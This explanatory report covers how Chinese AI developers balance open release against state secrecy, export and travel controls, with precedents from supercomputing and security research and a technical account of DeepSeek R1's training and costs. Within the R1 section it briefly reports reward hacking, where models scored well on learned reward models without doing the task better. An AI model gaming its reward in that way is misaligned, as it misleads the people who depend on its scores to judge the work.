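# Chinese AI developers between open publication and state secrecy

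## What Chinese AI developers can publish and what the state can make secret

In January 2025 DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, let anyone download R1, a reasoning model nearly as good as the best American ones, for free. Within weeks the press reported that some of its staff could no longer travel freely. Chinese developers have released many more models since, but it is unclear whether they will continue as the models improve or whether the state will make them keep their work secret.

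### What a developer can publish or hold back

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Releasing them is only one of several decisions, and a company can be generous with some parts of its work and silent about the rest. Six things matter here:

1. The weights. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines, alter it and pass it on, and the developer cannot call the copies back.
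2. Method papers. A good account of a model's design and training lets a competent rival repeat the work, at the cost of the rival's own time and computing power.
3. Training data and code. Without these, outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch or see what it learned from.
4. Test results, on ability and on safety. If the weights are public, outsiders can run the tests again.
5. The existence of a model. A company can train a system, use it internally and tell nobody.
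6. The freedom of staff to travel and speak. Much of what a laboratory knows is in its researchers' heads, and it gets out through conferences, conversations and changes of job.

*Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), treats openness as a gradient. At one end are models that nobody outside the company can use. A "closed" model usually means one that outsiders can use only through its owner's website, app or programming interface (API), which lets customers' software send requests to the owner's servers. An open-weight model has weights that anyone may download and run. "Open source" strictly also requires code and enough information to rebuild or modify the system. Many people would add the training data, which companies seldom release. As The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* points out, Chinese officials and companies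 use one word, *kaiyuan*, for open weights and also for shared research, developer tools and data sets, so a Chinese promise of "open source" may not include weights.

Reasons for withholding also differ. In commercial closure, a company keeps weights or methods back to protect its revenue or competitive position. In a May 2026 article in The Strategist, technicians at Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, said their research team favoured open release, while the marketing team wanted the higher income from a closed product. In state-directed concealment, the state orders or presses a developer to withhold. A developer may also hold a model back because it fears misuse. All three look the same from outside, because the only visible sign is that nothing is published. Telling them apart takes other evidence, such as an official order, a refused licence or a new price list. Some cases will stay mixed,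 because a company can guess what officials want without being told.

### How Chinese labs came to publish before 2025

Chinese companies' open AI development partly began with American models. In October 2022 the US government restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China, and a month later OpenAI released ChatGPT. Chinese companies hurried to produce their own models, and according to Meinhardt and colleagues, many built on Llama, Meta's open-weight family. They also released open models themselves. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, introduced its first Qwen model in April 2023 and released Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 in June and September 2024. DeepSeek published V2 in May 2024 and V3 that December.

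Alibaba put tighter licences on the 3-billion-parameter and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, and according to the same brief, DeepSeek's licence for V3 limited redistribution and large-scale commercial use. Not every company agreed that publishing was wise. The head of Baidu, the search company, was among the most vocal defenders of closed models in China, and Baidu did not release the weights of a flagship model until June 2025.

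DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave the fullest explanation of why a Chinese company would give its work away. Liang's quantitative hedge fund, High-Flyer, paid for DeepSeek. In a July 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, the interviewer asked what would protect the company once rivals copied its published designs. Its V2 model had just introduced a new form of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates the words of a text to one another, which cut memory use to between 5% and 13% of what the common design needed. Liang answered that keeping models closed gives only temporary protection, since even OpenAI's secrecy had not stopped others from catching up. Liang said DeepSeek's lasting advantage was its team, which learned from each project and would do the next one better. Liang added that the company lost nothing by publishing and earned respect, and that researchers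 enjoy seeing others build on their ideas.

Liang also made a national argument that, after thirty years of turning other people's inventions into products, it was time for Chinese companies to contribute. When asked whether DeepSeek would later close its models, as OpenAI and the French company Mistral had done, he replied, "We will not change to closed source."

DeepSeek gave these reasons for publishing when it had a rich parent and no outside investors, and its founder, Liang, said it was short of chips, not money. A company can more easily give its models away when no investor expects a return. By July 2026 Liang was courting investors. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, which draws on leaked minutes of one of his meetings with them, most of DeepSeek's revenue came from businesses. ChinaTalk infers that these businesses were paying for API access, since the open licence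 brings in nothing when a customer runs the model on its own machines. Each free copy may therefore lose DeepSeek a sale, though it also advertises the model. The argument about the team holds up better. "There are no secrets in technology," Liang said in 2024, "but replication requires time and cost." If the know-how lies with the researchers, a government that wants to keep it at home has reason to watch them even while the weights are free to download.

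The state had encouraged openness for years without ordering it. Its 2017 New Generation AI Development Plan called for "open source and openness", and in the 14th Five-Year Plan, which began in 2021, it encouraged institutions to publish their code to speed up science and technology. Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that official help for open models came mostly through a favourable environment (talent, computing infrastructure, public research money) rather than direct subsidy, and that DeepSeek succeeded with little direct state support, if any. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warns against reading too much into the 2017 slogan, because its drafters wrote it before large language models existed and had technology sharing in general in mind. Webster is also certain that the government can stop a company from releasing weights, "whether through legal or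 other means".

### State secrets and work secrets

The state had the legal means to impose secrecy before R1. China has had a Law on Guarding State Secrets since 1988. The standing committee of its legislature revised the law in 2010 and again in February 2024, and the latest revision took effect on 1 May 2024. The National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) defines a state secret as a matter that bears on national security and interests, that officials have identified through a legal procedure, and that only a limited number of people may know for a given time. Article 13 includes science and technology among its categories, alongside defence, diplomacy and the economy. Unless other rules apply, secrecy lasts up to thirty years at the highest of the three levels, twenty at the middle level and ten at the lowest.

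The law requires every enterprise and citizen to keep state secrets. Heavier duties, such as appointing secrecy staff, classifying material and vetting it before publication, fall on what Article 7 calls state organs and units involving state secrets. A private AI company with a classified defence contract would be such a unit, but one that sells a chatbot and handles nothing classified seems not to be. *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (2024), by the law firm WilmerHale, interprets Article 8 as requiring every organisation to set up a secrecy office, whether or not it is likely to encounter a secret. That reading looks too broad, because Article 8 uses the narrower term defined in Article 7.

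A Communist Party body leads secrecy work nationwide. Below it, the national secrecy administration, alone or with the ministry concerned, lists what counts as secret in each field, and the Central Military Commission does the same for military matters. Classifying individual items is a separate decision. Under Article 17 of the National People's Congress' *中华人民共和国保守国家秘密法* (2024), central and provincial bodies can classify items at all three levels of secrecy, and city-level bodies can classify them at the lower two. These bodies can also authorise other units to classify. In special circumstances, the national or a provincial secrecy department can grant that authority.

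Under the implementing regulations that took effect in September 2024, a new training method could become a state secret within a month. Suppose that a laboratory which already counts as a unit involving state secrets develops a method that seems to meet the legal definition but does not appear on any list. Article 25 of the State Council's *中华人民共和国保守国家秘密法实施条例* (2024) requires the laboratory to propose a secrecy level, begin protecting the method at once and report it within ten working days. The secrecy department then has ten working days to rule. From the first day, the laboratory would have to withhold the paper describing the method. Such units must in any case review each item before they make it public.

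Outsiders might not learn of the decision, because the law requires officials to publish the lists only "within a relevant range". They cannot tell from the statute whether any list covers language models. WilmerHale expected the wider power to delegate classification to cause uncertainty and self-censorship. The regulations partly address this concern by requiring authorisations to be in writing and barring the unit that receives one from passing it on, but they don't help a researcher who has to guess whether a result is safe to publish.

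The 2024 revision also introduced "work secrets". Article 64 defines these as matters that organs and units produce or obtain in carrying out their functions, which are not state secrets but whose disclosure would have some adverse effect. The standard is low and the wording is loose. WilmerHale feared that it might cover ordinary business research. Geotechnopolit, who writes a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, disagreed in *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?*, which traced the term to the Civil Servant Law of 2005, likened it to the American category of controlled unclassified information, and argued that it mainly binds government staff. The regulations of July 2024, issued after both comments, tend to support the second reading, because they have central state bodies define the work secrets of their own sectors. For an AI company the risk is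 indirect, since it could encounter work secrets through a government customer or a state research project. There is also a precedent for applying the term beyond government staff. As Geotechnopolit acknowledges, the 2023 revision of the Anti-Espionage Law obliges any citizen or organisation to keep the counter-espionage work secrets that they know.

### Leaving the country

The state can legally stop a researcher from leaving China in two ways. The first, under the secrecy law, applies to people in posts that involve state secrets. They need approval for every trip abroad, and officials must refuse it if they think the trip would endanger national security or cause major loss to national interests. The employer's personnel department and secrecy office give an opinion first, then the body with authority over the person's appointment and foreign travel decides. The traveller takes secrecy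 training before leaving and reports on matters abroad.

This approval was already required in the 2010 version of the law, as the comparison of old and new texts in NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) shows, although WilmerHale presented it as new in 2024. The revision added a limit on people who have left such a post. During a cooling-off period, whose length the former employer sets, they may not go abroad in breach of the rules. The older law had restricted only their choice of new job and their disclosure of secrets. The 2024 text also provides for benefits or compensation to people whose rights these limits curtail. The travel rules apply automatically to AI researchers if their laboratory, or the authority above it, designates their jobs as secret.

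The other route applies to every Chinese citizen. The *Exit and Entry Administration Law of the People's Republic of China* (2012), as published by Refworld, opens by guaranteeing that the state protects citizens' legitimate rights to leave and enter. Article 12, in the Nantong government's English version (2017), lists the exceptions. Most concern people in legal trouble: criminal suspects and defendants, convicts who have not finished their sentences, and parties to unsettled civil cases whom a court has told to stay. The exception that matters for AI staff covers people who may endanger national security or interests. The competent departments of the central government decide whom it covers, and the clause requires neither criminal suspicion nor a classified job. Song (2022), in *Exit regulation in the People's Republic of China*, says systematic reviews of the exit system are rare.

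An employer can also collect its employees' passports without any published order. Outsiders then have even less evidence than they do with an exit ban, and they can't easily tell company policy from state pressure.

### The export catalogue

Export law can restrict whether a technology leaves China even when secrecy law does not limit who may know about it. Its main instrument is the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export, which the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology maintain together. Nobody may export a technology on the prohibited list. Exporters need a licence for technologies on the restricted list. For technologies on neither list, the parties must register the contract before export.

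Licensing has two stages. The exporter first applies to its provincial commerce department, which reviews the trade aspects while the science and technology department reviews the technical ones. The exporter cannot begin substantive negotiations with the foreign buyer until both departments approve and it receives a letter of intent. Once it has a signed contract, it applies for the licence. The rules apply to anyone who transfers technology from China to another country through trade, investment or technical cooperation, and they cover the sale and licensing of patents, know-how and technical services. Exports of goods fall under separate regulations.

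This area of trade law drew little attention until August 2020, when the Trump administration was pressing ByteDance, the Beijing company that owns TikTok, to sell the app's American business. On 28 August the two ministries issued the first revision of the catalogue since 2008. They added 23 restricted items, including technology for pushing personalised information to users on the basis of data analysis, a description that fits the algorithm that chooses TikTok's videos. ByteDance announced two days later that it would comply. A buyer could still bid for the app, but the algorithm that made it valuable now needed a Chinese export licence, and the sale did not go through that year. When Washington renewed the pressure in 2023, the Ministry of Commerce stated that any sale would involve exporting technology and would need the Chinese government's approval.

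The episode showed that Beijing could require an export licence for a private company's software within weeks, in the middle of a negotiation, by adding an entry to a list. The rules are harder to apply to open weights because they were written for an exporter with a foreign recipient and a contract. A developer that posts a model on a public website has no particular recipient and signs no contract.

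## Two Chinese fields that stopped reporting their results before 2025

Chinese researchers in at least two technical fields had competed hard for international attention but largely stopped well before R1. The fields are supercomputing, where outsiders have never seen a written order to stop, and software security, where a formal rule followed informal pressure.

### Supercomputers missing from the TOP500

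The TOP500 ranks the world's fastest supercomputers every June and November. Entry is voluntary. An operator runs a standard test called Linpack, which times the machine as it solves a large set of equations, and submits the result. China first took the top place in 2010, and its Sunway TaihuLight still led in 2017 with 93 petaflops, or 93 million billion calculations a second. Jack Dongarra, a co-founder of the list, recalled in the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China has more supercomputer power than any other country* that countries treated a place in the top ten as a trophy.

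In 2018 Chinese state media reported three prototypes of exascale machines. An exascale machine performs at least a billion billion calculations a second, more than ten times TaihuLight's speed. Two of the systems that followed, Sunway OceanLight in Wuxi and Tianhe-3 in Tianjin, did not appear on the Top500 list. In 2022 Dongarra told Chik (*No sign of China's new supercomputers among world's Top500*) that the organisers had received no test results from either system.

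Accounts disagree on when China stopped reporting its supercomputer results. insideHPC's *Trying to Read China's New Top 100 Supercomputing List* (2025) gives 2017, while Jon Peddie Research's *China's LineShine tops the TOP500* reports no Linpack submissions after 2019. Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* gives around 2021, and a Reuters report in The Express Tribune (2026) gives 2023. The dates may differ because the accounts are counting different things. Chik reported that in 2022 the newest Chinese machines were missing from the TOP500, yet China still had more systems on the list than any other country. By November 2026 China had 18 systems on the list and the United States had 163, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026).

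American sanctions seem to have triggered the change. Tom's Hardware links it to the US government's addition of Sunway's Wuxi centre and the manufacturer Sugon to the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell to the organisations on it. A high ranking would have shown what those organisations could still build, and might have led Washington to target their remaining suppliers. The South China Morning Post's *China's supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight falls to sixth place* reports that the Global Times, a Communist Party tabloid, attributed the silence partly to the risk of sanctions.

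The evidence that the state forbade submissions is second-hand. Dongarra has said for years that Chinese researchers told him they were not permitted to submit. insideHPC noted that the exascale machines are also missing from a Chinese computing society's list of the country's top 100, which counts against the idea that the centres had merely lost interest in a foreign ranking. But big American cloud companies also leave machines off the TOP500, for their own reasons. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California told Reuters that if those companies entered, the current leading Chinese machine would not make the top five.

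Of the six things a developer can withhold, the Chinese centres held back test results and most official confirmation that the finished machines existed, but their scientists kept publishing papers. OceanLight and Tianhe-3 both appeared in papers connected with the Gordon Bell Prize, the top award in scientific computing. The trade article *Why Did China Keep Its Exascale Supercomputers Quiet?* discussed quantum simulation results from a new Sunway machine that the Wuxi centre had not yet unveiled.

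Such papers can reveal a lot about a machine. For example, *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) describes a drug-screening run on 20,480 nodes of LineShine, a later Chinese machine. Each node has two processors, and each processor can reach 60.3 trillion calculations a second. Multiplying these figures gives about 2.5 exaflops, roughly 90% of the whole machine's theoretical peak. Anyone who found those numbers in a paper could tell that the machine was among the fastest in the world, though they would still lack a Linpack score. For the older machines, Chik found that the public details were not enough to establish their capacity.

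The silence partly ended in June 2026, when LineShine, at the national centre in Shenzhen, entered the list in first place with 2.198 exaflops. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) describes a machine with custom Chinese processors and no graphics chips. Tom's Hardware suggests that disclosure had become safer because the machine contained no Western parts for Washington to cut off, and because its builders had reportedly used no public money. The Next Web's *China takes the supercomputer crown without US chips* points out that the builders have still not named the maker of the processors or the manufacturing process. OceanLight and Tianhe-3 are also still missing from the list, which includes five exascale systems. This partial disclosure is roughly what one would expect if fear of sanctions caused the silence, since Washington can no longer disrupt what the builders have published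 but might still reach the supplier they have not named.

### Hackers who stopped travelling

Hacking contests pay people to find flaws in widely used software. At Pwn2Own in Vancouver, prizes in 2018 ranged from $15,000 to $150,000 per discovery, and the software's makers usually received the details so they could fix the flaws. The South China Morning Post reported that Chinese teams took the top five places in 2017, and that three of those teams were from the internet company Tencent. No Chinese team took part in 2018, and *Welcome to Pwn2Own 2018* (Childs, 2018) listed only five entrants.

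Outsiders learned of the restriction from the absence of Chinese participants and from people it affected. Beijing Chaitin Technology, a security company, said that the government had told it at the end of 2017 not to take part, according to the South China Morning Post's *China discourages its hackers from foreign competitions so they don't help others*. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), a study for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, attributes the ban to the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. Neither account cites the text of an order. CyberScoop tried to contact ten Chinese researchers for *China's government is keeping its security researchers from attending conferences*, and most of the few who replied declined to comment.

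Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations told CyberScoop that under the restriction, researchers could no longer attend events abroad or report flaws to third parties, but could still report or sell them to the software's makers. They mainly lost the freedom to travel and speak, and the chance to show their results in public.

No single event clearly triggered the change, but the motive is easier to see. Intruders can exploit a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker, until the maker repairs it, so disclosing the flaw destroys most of its value to a spy agency. In 2017 Zhou Hongyi, the head of the security company Qihoo 360, said that knowledge of such flaws "should remain in China". That year the FBI also arrested a Chinese security expert at an American conference, which made travel riskier for some researchers.

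China then built up its own contests. The Tianfu Cup began in Chengdu in November 2018, according to War on the Rocks' *From World Champions to State Assets*. Chat records leaked from i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, mention a request to the police ministry for zero-days found at the contest. Winnona DeSombre Bernsen, who studied the records, told Insurance Journal (2025) that the contest was a "likely vulnerability feeder system" for the ministry.

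### The 2021 reporting rules

The state put part of this policy into writing on 12 July 2021, when the industry ministry, the internet regulator and the police ministry issued rules that took effect on 1 September (Mok, 2021, *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*). Companies must report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days of learning of them. Researchers may not publish details before a repair is available unless the ministry agrees. They also may not give details to anyone overseas except the product's maker, according to The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*. Foreign makers can still hear of a flaw, but the ministry is likely to know about it before they have repaired it.

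In November 2021 a researcher in Alibaba's cloud division found a severe flaw in Log4j, free software that runs in millions of systems, and followed normal good practice by privately telling the foundation that maintains it. A month later the ministry suspended Alibaba Cloud from an information-sharing partnership for six months, apparently because it had not told the ministry promptly. In *Dragon tails*, also for the Atlantic Council, Scott, Brackett and colleagues (2022) could not establish whether the ministry relied on the new rules or on a clause in the company's contract.

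To test whether the rules had reduced the flow of reports abroad, Scott and colleagues also counted how often five software suppliers publicly credited Chinese organisations with finding flaws. At Microsoft, monthly credits fell from 59 in June 2020 to 11 in July, when a draft law first made the reporting duty public. They averaged under 11 a month afterwards. Scott and colleagues estimated from the earlier trend and from credits to finders outside China that the average would otherwise have been about 27.

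Qihoo 360 accounted for 691 of the 1,090 Chinese credits at Microsoft before July 2020 and only 11 afterwards. The US government had put the company on the Entity List on 5 June 2020. Credits to individuals, to organisations of unknown nationality and to nobody rose at the same time, so some of the work may have continued without being credited as Chinese. Scott and colleagues concluded that the American listing was a more likely cause of the decline than a chilling effect.

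They found no clear effect at Apple or VMware. The fifth supplier, F5, had no identifiable Chinese credits to lose, and a fall at Red Hat began in 2017, long before the rules. These results don't show that the rules were harmless, because the study came out only a year after the rules took effect and a flaw can take months to enter the public record. DigiChina's *Chinese Rules for Managing Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities Published in Draft Form* (2019) also shows that the ministry had published a draft in June 2019, a year before the earliest date that Scott and colleagues tested. Still, Chinese researchers had not withdrawn from the foreign market. In 2021 they received $4.2 million from American companies through one platform that pays for reported flaws, about 10% of the platform's total.

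Cary and Del Rosso found a sharper change inside China. The national computer emergency centre runs a public database of flaws in industrial control systems, which listed a few hundred a year from 2018 to 2020 but only ten in 2022. The industry ministry publishes nothing from its own database, but it must share reports with the police ministry and the emergency centre. The emergency centre's partners include an office of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence agency. This shows how flaws could reach state hackers, but not that any particular flaw did.

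Cary and Del Rosso's largest figures are for a separate scheme, through which they estimate that 151 companies give the intelligence ministry at least 1,955 flaws a year. The ministry does not publish what each company submits, so they added up the minimum quotas for membership.

Microsoft (2022) went further, writing in its annual *Digital Defense Report* that increased use of zero-days by attackers based in China "likely reflects" the first year of the rules. Microsoft sees many attacks, so its judgement deserves some weight, but it gave no count for China. Its first example dates from July 2021, before the rules took effect. Another was a flaw that a team revealed at the Tianfu Cup that October. Attackers were using it within days, so the contest alone could explain those attacks. The rules clearly gave the state earlier access to flaws, but it remains unproven that they led to more attacks.

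### Where the comparison with language models fails

The supercomputing centres lost little by not reporting their results, because a place on the TOP500 brings prestige but no revenue. Language models have paying customers, so DeepSeek would lose a product if the state ordered it to hide a flagship model altogether. It would lose less if it had to withhold only the weights, since it could still sell access through an API. If Segal's account is right, the limits on hacking contests worked in much the same way, since researchers had to stop showing their work in public but could still sell it to software makers.

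DeepSeek's private ownership would not protect it from such an order. Chaitin is also private, and it complied with an instruction that the government had apparently never published. But DeepSeek would have more to lose by complying. Tencent and Alibaba could stop looking for flaws in other companies' software without much harm to their main businesses, whereas models are DeepSeek's main business.

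The comparison is weaker still because a state usually loses less when foreigners obtain a model than when they learn of a software flaw. A flaw is of little use to an intruder once the software's maker repairs it, so a state that wants to exploit flaws has a reason to hide them. A model still works for its developer however many foreigners download it, and those who build on it spread Chinese technology, which Beijing has generally encouraged. The state would need some other reason to keep weights at home, such as denying rivals a method or keeping a dangerous ability out of foreign hands. The two cases are more alike if a model is very good at finding software flaws, because foreign companies could download it and repair the same flaws that Chinese agencies wanted to exploit.

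Hidden models would also be harder to notice than hidden supercomputers. The TOP500 appears on a fixed schedule, so observers can see when a machine is missing, and the scientists who use a supercomputer want credit for their results. A company can use an unreleased model internally without any outside scientist writing about it.

The supercomputing case is the better guide to what developers may disclose about their chips. A laboratory that trains on restricted American chips, or on Chinese chips whose maker fears sanctions, has a similar reason to keep quiet about its hardware. It can still publish its model's weights, because they do not show which chips were used in training.

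## January 2025: what DeepSeek published with R1 and what it kept back

DeepSeek launched R1 on 20 January 2025, according to the congressional testimony of the policy analyst Adam Thierer. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of working before it answers. OpenAI had released the first such model, o1, in September 2024 without explaining how to build one. DeepSeek explained its method in a preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which it expanded in January 2026. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed account with a long supplement, appeared in Nature in September 2025. Most of the training settings, the cost of R1 and the safety tests became public only with the Nature version, eight months after DeepSeek released the weights.

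### The base model

DeepSeek built R1 from V3-Base, the raw model behind its V3 release of December 2024. Pre-training, the first and most expensive phase, teaches a model to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a huge body of text, and V3-Base was pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). In this design, called a mixture of experts, most layers contain many small sub-networks, and a router selects a few of them for each token. The amount of computation therefore depends mainly on the 37 billion parameters in use.

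Such a router can go wrong by sending most tokens to the same few experts. Developers usually discourage this with a penalty during training, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek mostly relied instead on giving each expert a number that affects only the router's choice. After each training step, it lowered the number for overloaded experts and raised it for underloaded ones. The V3 report describes many engineering choices at this level of detail, including how to do much of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers to save memory and time.

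### R1-Zero: learning from answers that a program can check

Developers normally follow pre-training with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good example answers. DeepSeek skipped this step for an experimental model, R1-Zero, because it suspected that human-written examples, which often omit the checking and false starts, would hold the model back.

R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a question, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. According to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, a correct answer to a mathematics or programming problem earned 1 and a wrong one 0. The program compared mathematical answers with a known result and ran code against test cases. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs, which are hard to check automatically. A second reward encouraged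 the model to put its reasoning between fixed markers, but nothing rewarded any particular way of reasoning.

DeepSeek turned these scores into training updates with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which its researchers had introduced in 2024. For each question $q$ the model writes a group of $G$ answers, $o_1$ to $o_G$, and each receives a reward $r_i$. The advantage of an answer is its reward compared with the rest of the group:

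$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the model writes four answers and only the first is right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The right answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong answer gets about −0.58. If three of the four were right, each right answer would get only +0.58 and the wrong one −1.73, so a rare success counts for more than a common one. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the comparison.

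Training then adjusts the model's parameters, $\theta$, to maximise this quantity, averaged over many questions:

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta D_i\Big)$$

$$\rho_i=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_i|q)}{\pi_{old}(o_i|q)},\qquad s_i=\frac{\pi_{ref}(o_i|q)}{\pi_\theta(o_i|q)},\qquad D_i=s_i-\log s_i-1$$

Here $\pi_\theta(o_i|q)$ is the probability that the current model gives to an answer, and $\pi_{old}$ is the probability under the version that generated it. Their ratio, $\rho_i$, starts at 1. Raising it for the correct answer increases the total, and so does lowering it for the wrong ones. The clip limits the gain from one batch of answers, because raising $\rho_i$ for a correct answer beyond $1+\varepsilon$ does not increase the total further. DeepSeek set $\varepsilon$ to 10 in the first reinforcement-learning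 stage of R1, so the ratio could rise elevenfold before reaching that limit.

The last term penalises drift from a reference copy of the model, whose probability for the answer is $\pi_{ref}$. If the reference gives an answer twice the probability that the current model does, $s_i$ is 2 and $D_i$ is 2 − 0.69 − 1, or about 0.31. DeepSeek multiplied $D_i$ by a $\beta$ of 0.001, so the penalty is tiny compared with an advantage of 1.73. It also replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps. Both choices allowed R1-Zero to move far from its starting point.

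The older standard method, proximal policy optimisation, trains a second network of similar size to predict how well an unfinished answer will turn out. This is hard when the model may change its approach several thousand words later. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves the memory the second network would need. In DeepSeek's own comparison on a 16-billion-parameter model, the older method did much worse than GRPO with its usual settings but nearly as well after careful tuning, so GRPO's main benefit is lower cost. *Testimony of Dr. Julia Stoyanovich* (2025) told Congress that GRPO works without a traditional reward model, but GRPO actually removes the predicting network. DeepSeek separately decided against a learned reward model for reasoning because it had seen models score well with such reward models without doing the task better, a problem known as reward hacking.

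DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 answers to each. Its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers to each question raised this to 86.7%. The answers also grew longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent.

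DeepSeek treats this as a model discovering how to reason, and Guo and colleagues write that self-checking seemed to "emerge organically". Two details in the Nature article and its supplement weaken that description. V3-Base had already read a great deal of mathematics and code, including worked reasoning, so it could produce some good attempts for training to reinforce. The word "wait" became common only after about step 8,000, close to step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the permitted length of an answer. Accuracy also jumped at that point. The gain in accuracy is real, but some of the change in style may have come from the longer limit.

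### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero was awkward to use. It mixed Chinese and English in one answer and wrote poorly on everyday subjects. DeepSeek built R1 in four stages to fix this:

1. It collected several thousand of R1-Zero's correct answers, had V3 and human annotators rewrite them in a readable style, and fine-tuned V3-Base on them.
2. It ran reinforcement learning on reasoning problems again, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.
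3. It had the resulting model answer many more questions and kept about 600,000 correct answers. To these it added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks, and it fine-tuned on the whole set.
4. It ran a second round of reinforcement learning for 1,700 steps, which also covered helpfulness and harmlessness. No program can check those, so it used learned reward models, but only for the last 400 steps. In an experiment with the helpfulness model, the reward had kept rising while performance on programming contests fell.

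Guo and colleagues report that accuracy on AIME fell from R1-Zero's 77.9% to 59.0% after the first stage, then rose to 74.0%, 78.1% and 79.8% over the next three. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses another model to judge general answers, the score rose from 24.7% for R1-Zero to 62.1% after the third stage and 87.6% at the end. The recipe therefore mainly made the model more usable. R1-Zero still scored higher than R1 on graduate-level science questions (75.8% to 71.5%) and on a Chinese mathematics olympiad (88.1% to 78.8%).

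The rewriting also made the model sound more human. R1 uses "I" in its reasoning more often than R1-Zero does, because DeepSeek thought users would prefer it. DeepSeek acknowledges in the supplement that this may lead users to trust the model more than they should, and that the lively style mainly reflects the company's engineering.

### R1 against o1

Both models are long out of date, but their scores explain why the release attracted attention. The supplement compares R1 with the December 2024 version of o1:

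| Test | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 90.8% | 91.8% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 30.1% | 47.0% |

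DeepSeek took o1's scores from official reports because it had difficulty reaching OpenAI's API from mainland China, so the two models may not have been tested under identical conditions. Old test questions could also have leaked into the training text. DeepSeek removed about six million passages that overlapped with mathematics tests, but its filter could not catch paraphrases. On AIME 2025, a fairer test because it took place after R1's training, R1 solved 75% of the problems and o1 solved 80%. R1 was close to o1 in mathematics and programming but well behind it in recalling facts.

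### Smaller models trained on R1's answers

DeepSeek also released six smaller models, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. It made them by distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. DeepSeek fine-tuned open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on the 800,000 examples from R1's third stage.

Distillation took less computing power than reinforcement learning and produced better results. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 72.6% on AIME 2024 after distillation, while a Qwen model of the same size scored 47.0% after DeepSeek trained it with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The smallest distilled model scored 28.9%, against 9.3% for GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model that does not reason at length.

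Anyone who downloads R1 can generate similar examples and train another model on them. A company or government that wanted to keep this ability at home would gain little by suppressing the method paper if it released the weights.

### What the training cost

The best-known cost figure, $5.6 million, is for training V3. The V3 report counts 2.664 million hours of Nvidia H800 chip time for pre-training, 119,000 for teaching the model to handle longer texts, and 5,000 for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. DeepSeek multiplied the total, 2.788 million hours, by an assumed rent of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million. The report says this excludes earlier research and trial runs.

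Developing R1 from V3 took much less computing than training V3 itself. According to the Nature supplement, R1-Zero took 101,000 GPU hours, creating the fine-tuning data took 5,000, and R1 took 41,000. At the same rental rate as for V3, $2 per GPU hour, that comes to $294,000. Adding V3 brings the total for the final runs to about $5.87 million.

The GPU hours DeepSeek reported for training V3 are plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general formulas to predict about 2.5 million hours for a model of this design. The prediction depends on V3's size, which anyone can confirm from its weights, and on the amount of training text, for which DeepSeek is the only source. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that some people doubted DeepSeek's figures, and that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had taken 30.84 million hours on better chips, eleven times as many. Most of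 that gap arises because Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters on every token, about eleven times V3's 37 billion, and Meta trained it on a similar amount of text.

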